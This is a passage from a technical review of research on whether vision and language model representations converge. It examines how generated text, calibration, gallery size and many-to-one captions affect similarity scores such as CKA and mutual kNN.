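| Missing facts | Captions that leave out the most gain the most, and any model that processes the new text benefits |
| Clearer category | Items move into the right groups, with little change in their order within a group |
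| Averaging | More tokens help whatever the cue, and a single written token does no better than the caption |
| Following instructions | Commands work better than statements, and any verb that produces a visual description works |

### Removing visual words and adding random ones

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write 256 tokens about each caption and then rewrite the result in neutral wording, keeping the event but leaving out words for sights, sounds, smells, textures or tastes. Agreement with both the vision encoder and the audio encoder fell, and the researchers conclude that the gain depends on sensory language.

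The published example shows that the rewriting removed more than sensory words. The SEE text about baseball had a catcher behind the plate in a helmet, chest protector and knee pads. In the rewritten version, the catcher is another individual in protective equipment, and the umpire is a third person. The word "catcher" identifies what is in the picture, even though it doesn't describe a sight or a sound. The test therefore shows that concrete content matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of describing appearance from the effect of naming people and objects. Rewriting alone is unlikely to have caused the fall, because agreement with the audio encoder rose when Qwen3 rewrote its visual texts in terms of sound.

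They also tested whether adding any visual words would raise agreement with the vision encoder. They drew ten random object properties from the 45,092 in Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects and their properties. Adding ten such words to a WIT caption lowered agreement, and replacing the caption with them lowered it further.

Visual words unrelated to the image therefore do not help. Wang and colleagues also take this result as evidence that the gain does not come from invented details. That is less certain, because they added the words to captions rather than to text the model had written, and a model's inventions are rarely random. For example, Qwen3 guessed that the stinking beetle was small and perhaps dark, which is true of many beetles. A harder test would replace such guesses with plausible but false ones, such as that the beetle was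 bright yellow. If the score hardly changed, the text would be helping by identifying a beetle rather than by describing this one correctly.

### What the instruction contributes

Wang and colleagues found that an instruction to imagine seeing something raises the score much more than a statement that only mentions seeing it. If a mention of sight were enough to make the model infer visual evidence, the statement should have done about as well. The instruction explains why the text is visual, but not why visual text brings the model's representations closer to those of a vision encoder.

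Following the instruction does not always help either. One WIT caption names the flag of a place in the Czech district of Plzeň-South, but the place name is missing letters and reads "ntice". Without a cue, Qwen3-32B wrote that the name might be misspelled but discussed only Czech municipalities, and the nearest captions included the flag of a Czech village and a coat of arms. With SEE, it began to imagine the flag, then suggested that "ntice" might mean "notice", and wrote nothing about how the flag looked. The coat of arms was still among the nearest captions, but the others were now for a mountain and a wine cellar, and the overlap with DINOv2 fell. This is a single sample, but it suggests that the content of the text matters more than the cue.

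The results for mismatched cues also fit this account. In the mixture formula, raising the probability of sight lowers that of sound, so a SEE prompt should move the vectors away from those of an audio encoder. It did so with 128 tokens, but with 256 the SEE texts agreed better with the audio encoder than the no-cue texts did. A long visual description probably helps by making clear what the item is. Averaging cannot explain differences between the cues, because at each length the model wrote the same number of tokens after all three prompts.

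If a cue changes how the model processes a caption, the representations of the caption's tokens should agree better with the encoder's before the model writes anything. In a single pass the cues lowered agreement, but the representations were averaged over the instruction's tokens as well as the caption's. A fairer test would put each cue before the caption and average over only the caption's tokens.

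### How much averaging explains

In the 2026 results on WIT, averaging over the written tokens accounts for roughly half of the gain in debiased CKA. The best single written token scored 0.107 higher than the average over the prompt, and averaging over all the written tokens added another 0.120. This split is approximate because the best token was picked by its score and the final layer puts the prompt at a disadvantage.

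Wang and colleagues tested averaging more directly by adding random noise to each text's average vector. They did this 100 times and compared the scores with the original average's score. The original scored higher when each text was paired with its own image, but this advantage disappeared when they shuffled the pairs. They conclude that noise reduction alone cannot explain why averaging helps.

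The test rules out only the possibility that averaging raises the score whatever the data. This was worth checking, because adding noise or shuffling the pairs did raise the scores from the ordinary form of CKA. We would also expect the test's result if averaging removes noise from a real signal, since shuffled images and texts share no signal for averaging to uncover.

Independent evidence also suggests that noise affects the score. He et al. raised alignment by averaging the vectors of captions that were processed separately, so no caption could affect another's hidden states.

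Noise reduction still does not fully explain why the written tokens raise the score. If every token carried the same signal with its own random error, the order in which tokens were added to the average would not matter. Wang and colleagues shuffled the hidden states after computing them. This left the final average unchanged, but the steady improvement along the text depended on the original order. Some stretches of text therefore contribute more than others, or contribute different things.

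### A stock phrase about recalling

The best evidence that something other than content can matter comes from adding a phrase that contains no information about the item. Wang and colleagues turned off Qwen3-14B's written reasoning, so it began its answers directly. Its text for the closed power station, for example, opened with "Visualizing the Poolbeg Generating Station". The researchers then added "Let me recall what I know" to the start of each text and scored the hidden states token by token. Agreement with DINOv2 rose sharply at the added phrase, before any detail of the scene had appeared.

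The phrase cannot have supplied missing facts or a category. Wang and colleagues interpret the spike as a change in the model's internal state, in which it retrieves stored information about the caption. But the phrase doesn't mention sight, so this would differ from the inference about evidence that they proposed in 2025.

The way the score works suggests a less interesting cause. Suppose that the hidden state of a token in text i is roughly

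hᵢ = c(captionᵢ) + w(wordᵢ),

where c depends on the caption and w on the word at that position. In freely written texts, the eighth word may be "station" in one and "the" in another, so w adds differences that have nothing to do with the images. When all 1,024 texts contain the same phrase, w is the same for every item, and centring the kernel removes it. What remains is information about the caption, which was in the context all along. A sharp rise could therefore occur without any act of recall.

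One could check this by inserting an equally common phrase of the same length but unrelated to recalling, such as "It is a warm day today". If agreement rose as much, the uniform wording would be the cause, but if only the recall phrase raised it, the case for a change of state would be much stronger.

Huh and colleagues found that the last token gave a clear signal only when the caption was placed inside a sentence announcing an image. That sentence was also the same for every item and added no facts about any of them, so the same question arises here.

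Either way, the phrase's direct effect on the average must be small, because its six words make up about 5% of a 128-token text.

### When one model processes another's text

If added text raises the score by changing the model's state, the gain should depend on which model processes the text, whereas good content should help any model. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B and the weaker OLMo3-7B-Think each write about the captions, then computed both models' hidden states for both sets of texts.

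The phases that appeared when Qwen3 processed its own texts did not appear when OLMo3 processed the same texts. A stock phrase that coincided with a sharp change in one model's representation did not coincide with one in the other's. The phases therefore depend on more than the words, and Wang and colleagues suggest that they depend on how a model processes its own text.

A model apparently doesn't need to have written a text to show the phases, as long as it resembles the model that did. When Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B each processed the other's texts, the phases hardly changed, and the scores differed mainly in their overall level. When gpt-oss-20b processed Qwen3-14B's texts, the curves changed more, and adding tokens to the average did not always raise the score.

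When scored over the whole text, however, OLMo3's representations agreed better with DINOv2 when it processed Qwen3's texts than when it processed its own. Since OLMo3 had not written those texts and showed none of their phases, the most likely reason is that their content was better. This is the clearest evidence that the words themselves account for much of the gain.

In the reverse exchange, which is harder to interpret, agreement first rose and then fell as Qwen3 processed OLMo3's texts. OLMo3 had placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station near Toronto, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such errors conflict with Qwen3's knowledge. Errors could also lower agreement without such a conflict, because placing the station in Ontario makes its text more like those about other Canadian places, while a power station looks much the same in either country. That similarity cannot fully explain the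 fall, since averaging kept improving OLMo3's scores on the same texts, so the effect of an error seems to depend partly on the model that processes it.

Wang and colleagues also scrambled the order of the written tokens and had the model process them again. Alignment fell but stayed above chance, which suggests that the words account for some of the alignment even when jumbled, and that grammar and order add to it.

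### Short captions gain and long captions lose

If generated text helps by supplying missing facts, it should help most when the caption leaves out a lot. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, tested this with DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, which wrote up to 128 tokens after a prompt to imagine seeing what the caption described. They report the difference

Δ = CKA(written text, images) − CKA(caption, images),

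where the second term uses the average hidden state of the caption's own tokens, from the same language model and without any prompt.

| Collection | Average caption length in tokens | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 11.9 | +0.099 |
| CC12M | 24.8 | +0.107 |
| WIT | 41.5 | +0.211 |
| Stanford Paragraph Captions | 53.8 | +0.014 |
| DOCCI | 140.8 | −0.144 |
| DCI | 167.0 | −0.067 |

The prompt average that Wang and colleagues used as their baseline included the instruction, which may have lowered it. The WIT baseline has no instruction, and the gain of 0.211 is still close to their 0.226, so the instruction is unlikely to explain much of their gain.

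WIT gained about twice as much as MS-COCO, even though its captions are more than three times as long. If generation helped only by adding tokens to average, the shortest captions should have gained the most. Missing facts explain these results better, because MS-COCO captions briefly describe a scene, while many WIT captions only name it. But the collections also contain different images, so Schnaus and colleagues repeated the test with captions of different lengths for the same images, using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

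| Caption | Δ on DCI | Δ on DOCCI |
|---|---|---|
| DCI's short caption, or DOCCI's first sentence | +0.131 | +0.087 |
| DCI's extended caption, or half of DOCCI's | −0.059 | −0.057 |
| Full caption | −0.071 | −0.108 |

A longer caption can make Δ negative without making the written text worse, because changing the caption changes both terms of Δ. Suppose the written text scores 0.33 with every caption, while the caption itself scores 0.20 when short and 0.40 when full. Then Δ falls from +0.13 to −0.07. These scores are invented, since Schnaus and colleagues report only the differences. Other experiments have found that captions agree better with images as they grow longer, up to a plateau, so the rise in the caption's own score probably explains much of the change in sign.

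The 128-token limit is one possible reason the written text scores below the caption, which a rising baseline does not explain by itself. DCI captions average 167 tokens, so the model cannot repeat an average-length one in full, and it often begins by restating the request. The average also leaves out the caption's own tokens, so the written text acts as a lossy summary. Letting the model write 500 tokens, or averaging over the caption and the written text together, would show whether the loss comes from the limit or from the writing itself.

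Schnaus and colleagues found the same pattern in a different task, searching for a rotation between image vectors and text vectors without any known pairs. On MS-COCO, the texts Qwen3-8B wrote gave better results with the base-size DINOv2 than either of two specialised text-embedding models. But on the three collections with detailed captions, those texts gave the worst results with every vision model.

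The reversal is also evidence against a visual cue helping by itself. The prompt always included the instruction to imagine seeing the scene, but the benefit disappeared once the caption contained the visual details.

### Broad groups or finer detail

Text that only identifies an item's category could raise the score considerably, because much of the agreement between vision and language models is coarse. Schnaus and colleagues grouped images and their human captions into clusters. The cluster centres agreed much better across the two kinds of model than the items within a cluster did. The ten strongest directions in each space captured most of the agreement measured by CKA, but it took about a hundred to capture most of the agreement measured by mutual kNN.

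These results show where ordinary captions agree with images, but not where generated text adds agreement. The tests of Qwen3-14B on WIT are more useful for that. Wang and colleagues grouped the images and the texts separately into 10, 20 or 50 clusters and compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index. The index averaged 0.040 for the captions and 0.095 for the generated texts, so generating text made the broad groups match better, though still poorly.

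Nearest-neighbour matches also increased, by more than broad groups can explain. The share of items whose single nearest neighbour matched rose from 2.7% to 5.2%, and the share of matches among the nearest ten rose from 7.8% to 12.1%. If the text only moved items into the right groups, each with more than ten members, and left the order within each group random, the single nearest neighbour would be a tenth as likely to match as each of the nearest ten. The gain of 4.3 percentage points for ten neighbours would then imply a gain of only about 0.4 points for one, but the actual gain was 2.5 points. Some of the improvement must therefore come from narrower distinctions, although these could still be small categories, such as maps of Mars, rather than details of individual images.

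More detailed captions narrow down what an image shows, but they don't single it out among a million others, even when the model writing them is given the image. Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini 3 model write new captions for a million WIT images. More detailed captions gave higher mutual kNN overall, but the score still fell as the gallery grew.

### Which explanations survive

The best-supported explanation is that the content of the added text raises the score. This would explain why OLMo3 did better with Qwen3's texts, why added text helps sparse captions but not full ones, and why a visual cue fails when the model writes about spelling. It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from adding facts missing from the caption and how much from making clearer what kind of thing the caption is about. An experiment could separate the two by having a model write only about what kind of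 thing each caption describes, at the same length as a full description.

Averaging accounts for a substantial part of the gain over the caption, but it cannot explain why scores differ between cues. The visual content gets into the text because the model follows instructions.

All of the results can be explained without assuming that the model infers what kind of evidence lay behind a caption, but they don't rule that out. The most direct test would keep the written words fixed and change only the cue. For example, one could place the SEE text about baseball after the SEE, HEAR and no-cue prompts in turn, and compute the text's hidden states each time. Any difference in alignment would then have to come from how the cue affects the model's processing of the same tokens.

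A much cheaper control is also missing from the studies of generated text by Wang and colleagues and by Schnaus and colleagues. It would represent each text by its word counts, with no neural network at all. A standard version gives text i one number for each word w:

xᵢ(w) = cᵢ(w) · log( n / n(w) )

Here cᵢ(w) is the number of times word w occurs in text i, n is the number of texts, and n(w) is the number of texts that contain w. If "okay" occurs in every text, its weight is log 1, or zero. The weighting therefore removes much of the stock preamble. One would then score these vectors against DINOv2 in the same way as the hidden states, using the same texts.

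If the score computed from word counts rose as much as the score from hidden states between the no-cue and SEE texts, word choice would be enough to explain the cue's effect. Choosing those words would still require knowledge, such as that a catcher wears a helmet, but the gain would not be evidence of a special visual state inside the model. If the word-count score rose much less, the hidden states would be capturing something that word counts miss. That might simply be that words such as "omelette" and "pancake" are related, so a natural next step would be a control that uses a fixed vector for each word.

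## What a similarity score cannot show

There is good evidence that two models with a high or rising similarity score agree more than unrelated models would, at least when the score is based on neighbours. The score does not show that they agree in detail or that their representations are the same. The agreement found so far between vision and language models is mostly broad, and their representations are far from identical. These limits also apply when added text raises the score.

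### Comparing a score with shuffled pairs

The formulas for chance given earlier differ from score to score and do not correct for searching for the best layers. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate chance from the data, using a method that works for any score. They keep the images in order and shuffle the captions, so the picture of fried rice might be paired with the caption of a skink. Shuffling removes only the pairing and preserves the lengths, distances and clusters within each set of vectors.

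They recompute the score after each of 200 shuffles and add the true score s to the list. They then find the value τ that marks the top 5% of the list, and calculate

s_cal = max( (s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0 )

If τ is 0.50, for example, a CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.20 and a CKA of 0.45 becomes 0. This correction is slightly stricter than the one given earlier for mutual kNN, because it subtracts a score that chance rarely exceeds rather than the average chance score.

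If a study reports the best of many layer pairs, the calibration has to repeat the search. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all of a model's layers at once, search for the best pair again and record its score. For M layer pairs whose chance scores have mean μ and spread σ, the expected maximum is at most about

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where C is a constant. In simulations with unrelated layers, the highest CKA rose as Gröger and colleagues increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. The bound grows slowly, though. Going from 384 layer pairs to 1,920 raises √(log M) by only 13%, and adjacent layers in a real network are similar, so they offer fewer independent chances.

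Width inflates ordinary CKA scores, which usually favours the same models because deep models also tend to be wide. Mutual kNN does not have this width bias.

### Which trends survive calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models and the same 1,024 items from WIT. For each score, they measured how strongly alignment correlated with the language models' ranking by performance:

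| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to near neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation. The trend in SVCCA, which compares the main directions of two representations after a linear map, also disappeared. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but they find little evidence that the overall geometry is converging. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. However, the trends in CKA and Procrustes distance did not vanish entirely, since their correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are well above zero.

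Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. With shuffled captions, ordinary CKA averages

√(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1)

where P is a model's *participation ratio*, roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary. If the directions have strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then P = (Σλ)²/Σλ². It is 100 for a hundred equally strong directions and close to 1 if one direction dominates. With ratios of 50 and 200 and 1,024 items, the average chance score is about 0.10.

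This chance level varies from layer to layer. Calibrating a maximum subtracts roughly the highest chance level of any layer pair, even if the highest actual score came from a different pair, and then rescales the result. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.40 and its highest chance level is 0.10, while a larger model has 0.44 and 0.20. Calibration turns their scores into 0.33 and 0.30, so the larger model now appears less aligned.

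Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained after calibration in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues used the middle or last layer instead of searching for the best one, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. The trend in debiased CKA, whose chance level is zero at every layer, changed by no more than 0.06.

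These results make it an open question again whether overall geometry converges. Shi and colleagues tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three models fall into order of size by chance one time in six. They had also predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its trend if they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but the trend still reversed.

Even after calibration, a trend in similarity scores can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between model size and mutual kNN, a neighbour-based score, when they clipped extreme values as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, the correlation was −0.92. The correlation for CKA also reversed, from 0.70 with clipping to −1.00 without it.

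### What counts as a high score

Two models could score higher than shuffled pairs merely by separating maps from photographs, so Herbst and colleagues added other comparisons. The lowest baseline uses untrained models, whose weights are random, but unlike shuffling it keeps the correct pairing. This matters because even an untrained language model tends to give similar vectors to captions that share words, and such captions often belong to similar pictures.

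In the middle are models that developers trained on images together with their captions. The table gives the mutual kNN between each model's own image and text vectors, with k = 10 and 1,024 items:

| Model trained on images and text | WIT | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

On COCO and DOCCI, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models score higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2. Herbst and colleagues used the best layers for these pairs but the final layer for the three models in the table. Searching all layers of the three models would have raised their scores by at most 0.016, so the choice of layers does not explain the result.

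Mutual kNN compares only the two lists of neighbours, so a higher score does not show that separately trained models match pictures with captions better than CLIP does. CLIP's training brings each image close to its own caption in a shared space, but it does not directly require the two lists to agree.

Pairs of models that process the same kind of data score highest. On WIT, two vision models reached 0.538 at their best layers, and two language models reached about 0.5. The vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B reached 0.143, which is far above the chance level of 0.01 but only about a quarter of the score for the two vision models.

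### Larger galleries

In a gallery of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. An earlier version of Koepke and colleagues' paper gives the example of the caption "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog", which names a Dutch island. In the small gallery, its nearest captions in OpenLLaMA included a Welsh beach, a Swiss mountain and a street in Vienna. In a gallery of a million items, they included other lighthouses, but also a beach, a map and a satellite image of Schiermonnikoog. The language model's neighbours had become much more relevant, but a vision model is unlikely to place a map near a lighthouse.

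Koepke and colleagues measured this effect by keeping the 1,024 original items as queries and searching for their neighbours in larger galleries. In this test, the mutual kNN of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10. The largest gallery held 15 million items from LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web. In that gallery, the two models' lists of ten neighbours shared less than 1% of their items on average.

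A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for a gallery of 15 million items, so the models are still related. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree perfectly in a gallery of any size. Models that agree only on broad categories could score far above chance, because knowing that an item is a lighthouse rules out nearly all of the other candidates.

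Agreement between models of the same kind of data fell much less. With k = 1, agreement between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the gallery grew, and agreement between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. These pairs are closely related, so they should agree more than most. But agreement between DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which were trained differently, also fell much less than agreement between vision and language models. Over the same range of gallery sizes, agreement within one kind of data at most halved, while agreement between vision and language fell about fiftyfold. Some pairs of models can therefore meet the demand for fine agreement.

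Koepke and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop. The score still fell when they reselected the best layers for each gallery, used larger models or replaced DINOv2 with CLIP.

### Neighbourhoods that grow with the gallery

A fixed k covers a different share of each gallery. Ten items are about 1% of 1,024 but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the same k tests agreement at much shorter distances in the larger gallery. Koepke and colleagues found that mutual kNN stayed roughly stable across gallery sizes when they set k to 1% of the gallery. In a gallery of a million, the tendency of stronger language models to agree better with DINOv2 disappeared with k = 10 but returned with k at 1%.

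Shi and colleagues make this scaling central to their reply. They searched for neighbours among 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, with k = 10, and measured how quickly the score fell. The table converts their slopes into the change each time the gallery doubles:

| Models compared | Typical change when the gallery doubles |
|---|---|
| Two language models with the same design and different random seeds | Falls by less than 1% |
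| Two vision models | Falls by about 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | Falls by about 33% |
| Chance | Falls by 50% |

When they instead increased k with the gallery size, the scores were nearly stable. At the same ratio of k to gallery size, the typical scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other. They conclude that the collapse reported by Koepke and colleagues comes at least partly from testing agreement at a finer scale.

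The two groups largely agree about the measurements but disagree about how to interpret them. When k is 1% of a gallery of 15 million, each neighborhood contains 150,000 items. A stable score at that scale means that the models still agree about broad regions, which supports a claim of shared categories but not the claim that vision and language models make the same distinctions between one lighthouse and another. A fixed k is the more useful test of that second claim, because two vision models mostly pass it.

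### What the broad agreement consists of

Koepke and colleagues also looked for the shared structure in ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into labelled categories. They measured the agreement between DINOv2, a vision model, and twelve language models, and compared it with a *ceiling*, the agreement between two vision models. The language models received descriptions long enough that more detail no longer helped. Agreement reached 83 to 92% of the ceiling when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58% with RSA, another similarity measure.

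The gap arises because CKA gives the most weight to the strongest directions of variation. Koepke and colleagues first compared models using only the strongest few directions in each, then added the rest. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA fell by only 0.01, because those three directions already carried 80% of its weight.

Adding the weaker directions changed the agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, by 0.02 at most. Each kind of model therefore has a consistent arrangement in these directions, and the two arrangements differ. This is the best evidence that the disagreement between vision and language models does not come from noise or poor measurement.

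Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions preserved most of the mutual kNN score on WIT, but stronger compression destroyed it. The shared structure is thus richer than three broad contrasts, but uses a small part of a language model's thousands of dimensions.

Vision and language models share some order among pictures within a category, as well as agreeing on the categories themselves. When Koepke and colleagues computed RSA separately inside each category, the models reached 77 to 85% of the ceiling, compared with 51 to 58% for the whole collection. Two vision models may also agree less within a category, which would lower the ceiling and raise the percentage. In the earlier version of the paper, Koepke and colleagues found that both models usually retrieved neighbours from the right category but rarely chose the same picture. This is compatible with the RSA result, because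 two rankings can be correlated and still have different items in first place.

### Several captions for one image

Huh and colleagues assumed in their idealised proof that images and sentences are paired one to one. Real collections don't meet this assumption. In WIT, 7.1% of captions belong to more than one image, and 24.6% of images have more than one caption. Koepke and colleagues found that departing from one-to-one pairing lowers mutual kNN even when the overall arrangement of the items hardly changes.

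The researchers used a collection with twelve generated images for each text prompt, starting with one image per prompt. As they added the others, an image's nearest neighbours were increasingly images made from the same prompt. Once all twelve were included, these could fill its whole list of ten nearest neighbours. The researchers had removed repeated copies of the text, so each prompt's neighbours were different prompts. The image and text lists then had little in common, although both were reasonable.

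| What they added | Mutual kNN, k = 10 | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| More images for each text | 0.119 to 0.012 | Stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 | Stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 |
| More captions for each image | 0.110 to 0.008 | Stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 | Stayed between 0.37 and 0.40 |

The stability of CKA and RSA shows that the fall in mutual kNN comes from the way it counts shared neighbours. Some of the fall in very large galleries may have the same cause. Koepke and colleagues removed near-duplicates from those galleries, but many different photographs of one building can remain, and a caption that names the building fits them all equally well. A low mutual kNN is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement when the items do not match one to one.

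### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Two representations can have the same neighbours, and so a perfect mutual kNN score, but place those neighbours at different distances. One model might place a lighthouse twice as far from its nearest neighbour as the other does, relative to each model's typical distances. Gröger and colleagues found some evidence of this in real models. After calibration, a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement, even though mutual kNN showed agreement.

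Most of their neighbour scores were local and most of their distance scores covered the whole collection, so their comparison did not clearly separate the type of score from its scale. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. As a global counterpart to neighbour lists, they used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items. For n items it has n − 1 links. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, regardless of length.

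After calibration, this score also rose with model capability. Its rank correlation with mutual kNN was 0.968 across 204 pairs of models. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations across the whole collection as well as on local ones.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Otherwise, replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models, so the high correlation with mutual kNN mostly follows from how the tree is constructed. Links between separate groups would be better evidence of global agreement. The models shared more of these than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number rose with model size.

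The second part of You and colleagues' study is more informative. They kept the shared neighbours and shared tree links but gave each a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

w = exp( −|log D_A − log D_B| / τ )

Here D_A and D_B are the two models' distances, each divided by a large typical distance in that model, and τ sets the tolerance (it is unrelated to the calibration threshold). A small τ gives almost no credit unless the distances nearly match. The last two columns show how much of the original score remained:

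| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score that remained | Tree score that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At τ = 0.01, even a 10% difference in distance gets almost no weight, so the fall to about 6% does not by itself show a large mismatch. If the differences in log distance follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.17, the average weight is 1/(1 + 0.17/τ), or 85%, 37% and 6% for the three values of τ, which is close to the observed figures for neighbours. The distances to shared neighbours would then typically differ by about 18%. This is a rough estimate, because the scores are calibrated and come from the best layers.

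An 18% mismatch still matters because it is larger than the gap in distance between OpenLLaMA's results for k = 1 and k = 10. In Koepke and colleagues' small gallery, the model's average cosine similarity was 0.50 for k = 1 and 0.40 for k = 10. For vectors of length one, these correspond to distances of about 1.00 and 1.10.

Any stricter test must lower the score, so You and colleagues put more weight on the trend. As they required distances to match more closely, the advantage of more capable models shrank at both the local and the global scale. The same happened with video and text, and with a distance measure that accounts for the local shape of the data. More capable models thus share more neighbours, but the match between their distances doesn't improve as much.

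Different distances need not mean that two models have learned different relations. In an idealised setting, Shi and colleagues proved that two learners with different training objectives can end up with the same order of distances but different values. If the first learner's squared distance between two items is D, the second learner's is

2(1 − e^(−D/(2t)))

where t is a constant of the training objective. This curve always rises, so it preserves every neighbour list and every spanning tree, but it compresses long distances and lowers CKA. If real vision and language models differed only in this way, one could reasonably say that they had learned the same relations on different scales.

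Shi and colleagues tested that possibility on 136 pairs of real models. They first fitted a straight line from one model's squared distances to the other's, and then allowed any curve that never falls. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy. Almost all the disagreement left after the straight-line fit would therefore remain under any common change of scale. The representations of current vision and language models differ in substance, even though they share many neighbours.

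### What this means for added text

Several of these problems are smaller when researchers compare one language model under two prompts. The model's width, its number of layers and the encoder stay the same, so the gain cannot come from a larger network. Wang and colleagues, who studied text that a model writes itself, also did not search for the best layers in their main comparisons. They used mutual kNN in 2025 and debiased CKA in 2026, and neither score's chance level depends on the prompt. For 1,024 items, a formula by Shi and colleagues puts the typical chance variation in debiased CKA at about 0.0014. The rise from 0.184 for the prompt to 0.410 for the written text is more than a hundred times that variation.

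With ordinary CKA, the chance level can change with the prompt even when the model's weights are fixed, so the calibration should be repeated for each prompt. A fuller text can make the model's vectors vary in more directions without changing their width. If their participation ratio rose from 20 to 80 while the encoder's stayed at 50, the chance level for 1,024 items would double from 0.03 to 0.06. The reversals in the BLOOMZ models are also a reason to report the effect of a prompt with and without clipping.

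In one test on WIT, writing a description raised Qwen3-14B's mutual kNN with DINOv2 from 0.078 to 0.121. That closed a little under a tenth of the gap to 0.538, a score two vision models can reach. The comparison is approximate because the studies chose layers and prepared vectors differently, but the language model clearly remained much less similar to DINOv2 than another vision model can be.

Keeping the model fixed doesn't make the similarity score less coarse, because a prompt can raise the score by helping the model sort items into broad groups. Writing text also improved Qwen3-14B's match for the single nearest neighbour, but one item in 1,024 is the same fraction as nearly 15,000 items in a gallery of 15 million, so the test is still coarse compared with those on Koepke and colleagues' larger galleries.

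Wang and colleagues' experiments on sensory prompts and self-written text used about 1,000 items at a time. In the closest test on a large gallery, Koepke and colleagues used a million new captions and found that fuller text can raise agreement, although agreement still fell as the gallery grew. However, a Gemini model wrote those captions from the images, so they could contain details that a language model could not infer from the original caption. Koepke and colleagues did not test sensory prompts or descriptions that the language model wrote itself, so we do not yet know whether those effects persist in a large gallery.

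Either result is plausible. Asked to imagine the scene for the lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog, the model might write about a tower, a lamp and the sea. That could move the caption away from the map of the island and towards other lighthouses, an improvement that would hardly show in the small gallery. In a gallery of thousands of lighthouses, however, the model would need to know this one's colour and shape. If it guessed, the invented details could draw the caption towards the wrong lighthouses.

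More than 2,000 WIT images have the caption "Town hall", and a language model that receives only those words cannot tell the buildings apart. It may write a different description each time, but the differences would come from random sampling, not from the images.

A direct test would have a model write 128 tokens for each of a million captions and compare the written texts with the captions alone at k = 10 and k = 10,000. A gain only at k = 10,000 would mean that writing helps identify broad kinds of things, while a gain at both would show that it also helps with much finer distinctions. Weighting the shared neighbours by how well their distances match, as You and colleagues did, would show whether the written text also brings the distances closer to the encoder's.

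## Whether the model uses the structure the score detects

A high similarity score shows that an observer can detect some of an encoder's structure in a language model's hidden states, but the model uses that structure only if changing it would change the model's answers. An observer could easily detect structure that the model doesn't use, because the vectors that agree best with DINOv2 are averages that the researchers calculate but the model does not. A model can combine information from many tokens through attention, but it weights them unequally, and an average that used Qwen3-14B's attention weights agreed less well with DINOv2 than the plain average did.

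### Two models with the same kernel

Suppose two models assign the same two numbers to each of four captions. The first number is positive for food and negative for buildings, and the second is positive for things from Asia and negative for things from Europe. When asked whether the thing described is edible, model A bases its answer on the first number and model B on the second.

| Caption | Vector in both models | Model A | Model B |
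|---|---|---|---|
| Fried rice in an omelette | (1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Filled pancakes | (1, −1) | Yes | No |
| Korean cultural centre | (−1, 1) | No | Yes |
| English abbey | (−1, −1) | No | No |

Models A and B produce identical vectors, so their kernels are identical and they get the same alignment score with any encoder. But model A answers all four questions correctly, while model B answers only two correctly.

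The score can also change while the model's answers stay the same. If model A's vectors gain a third number for colour, and the encoder also groups things by colour, alignment may rise even though model A still answers from the first number. A longer context could have this effect in a real language model if it adds visual information to the hidden states and later layers ignore that information.

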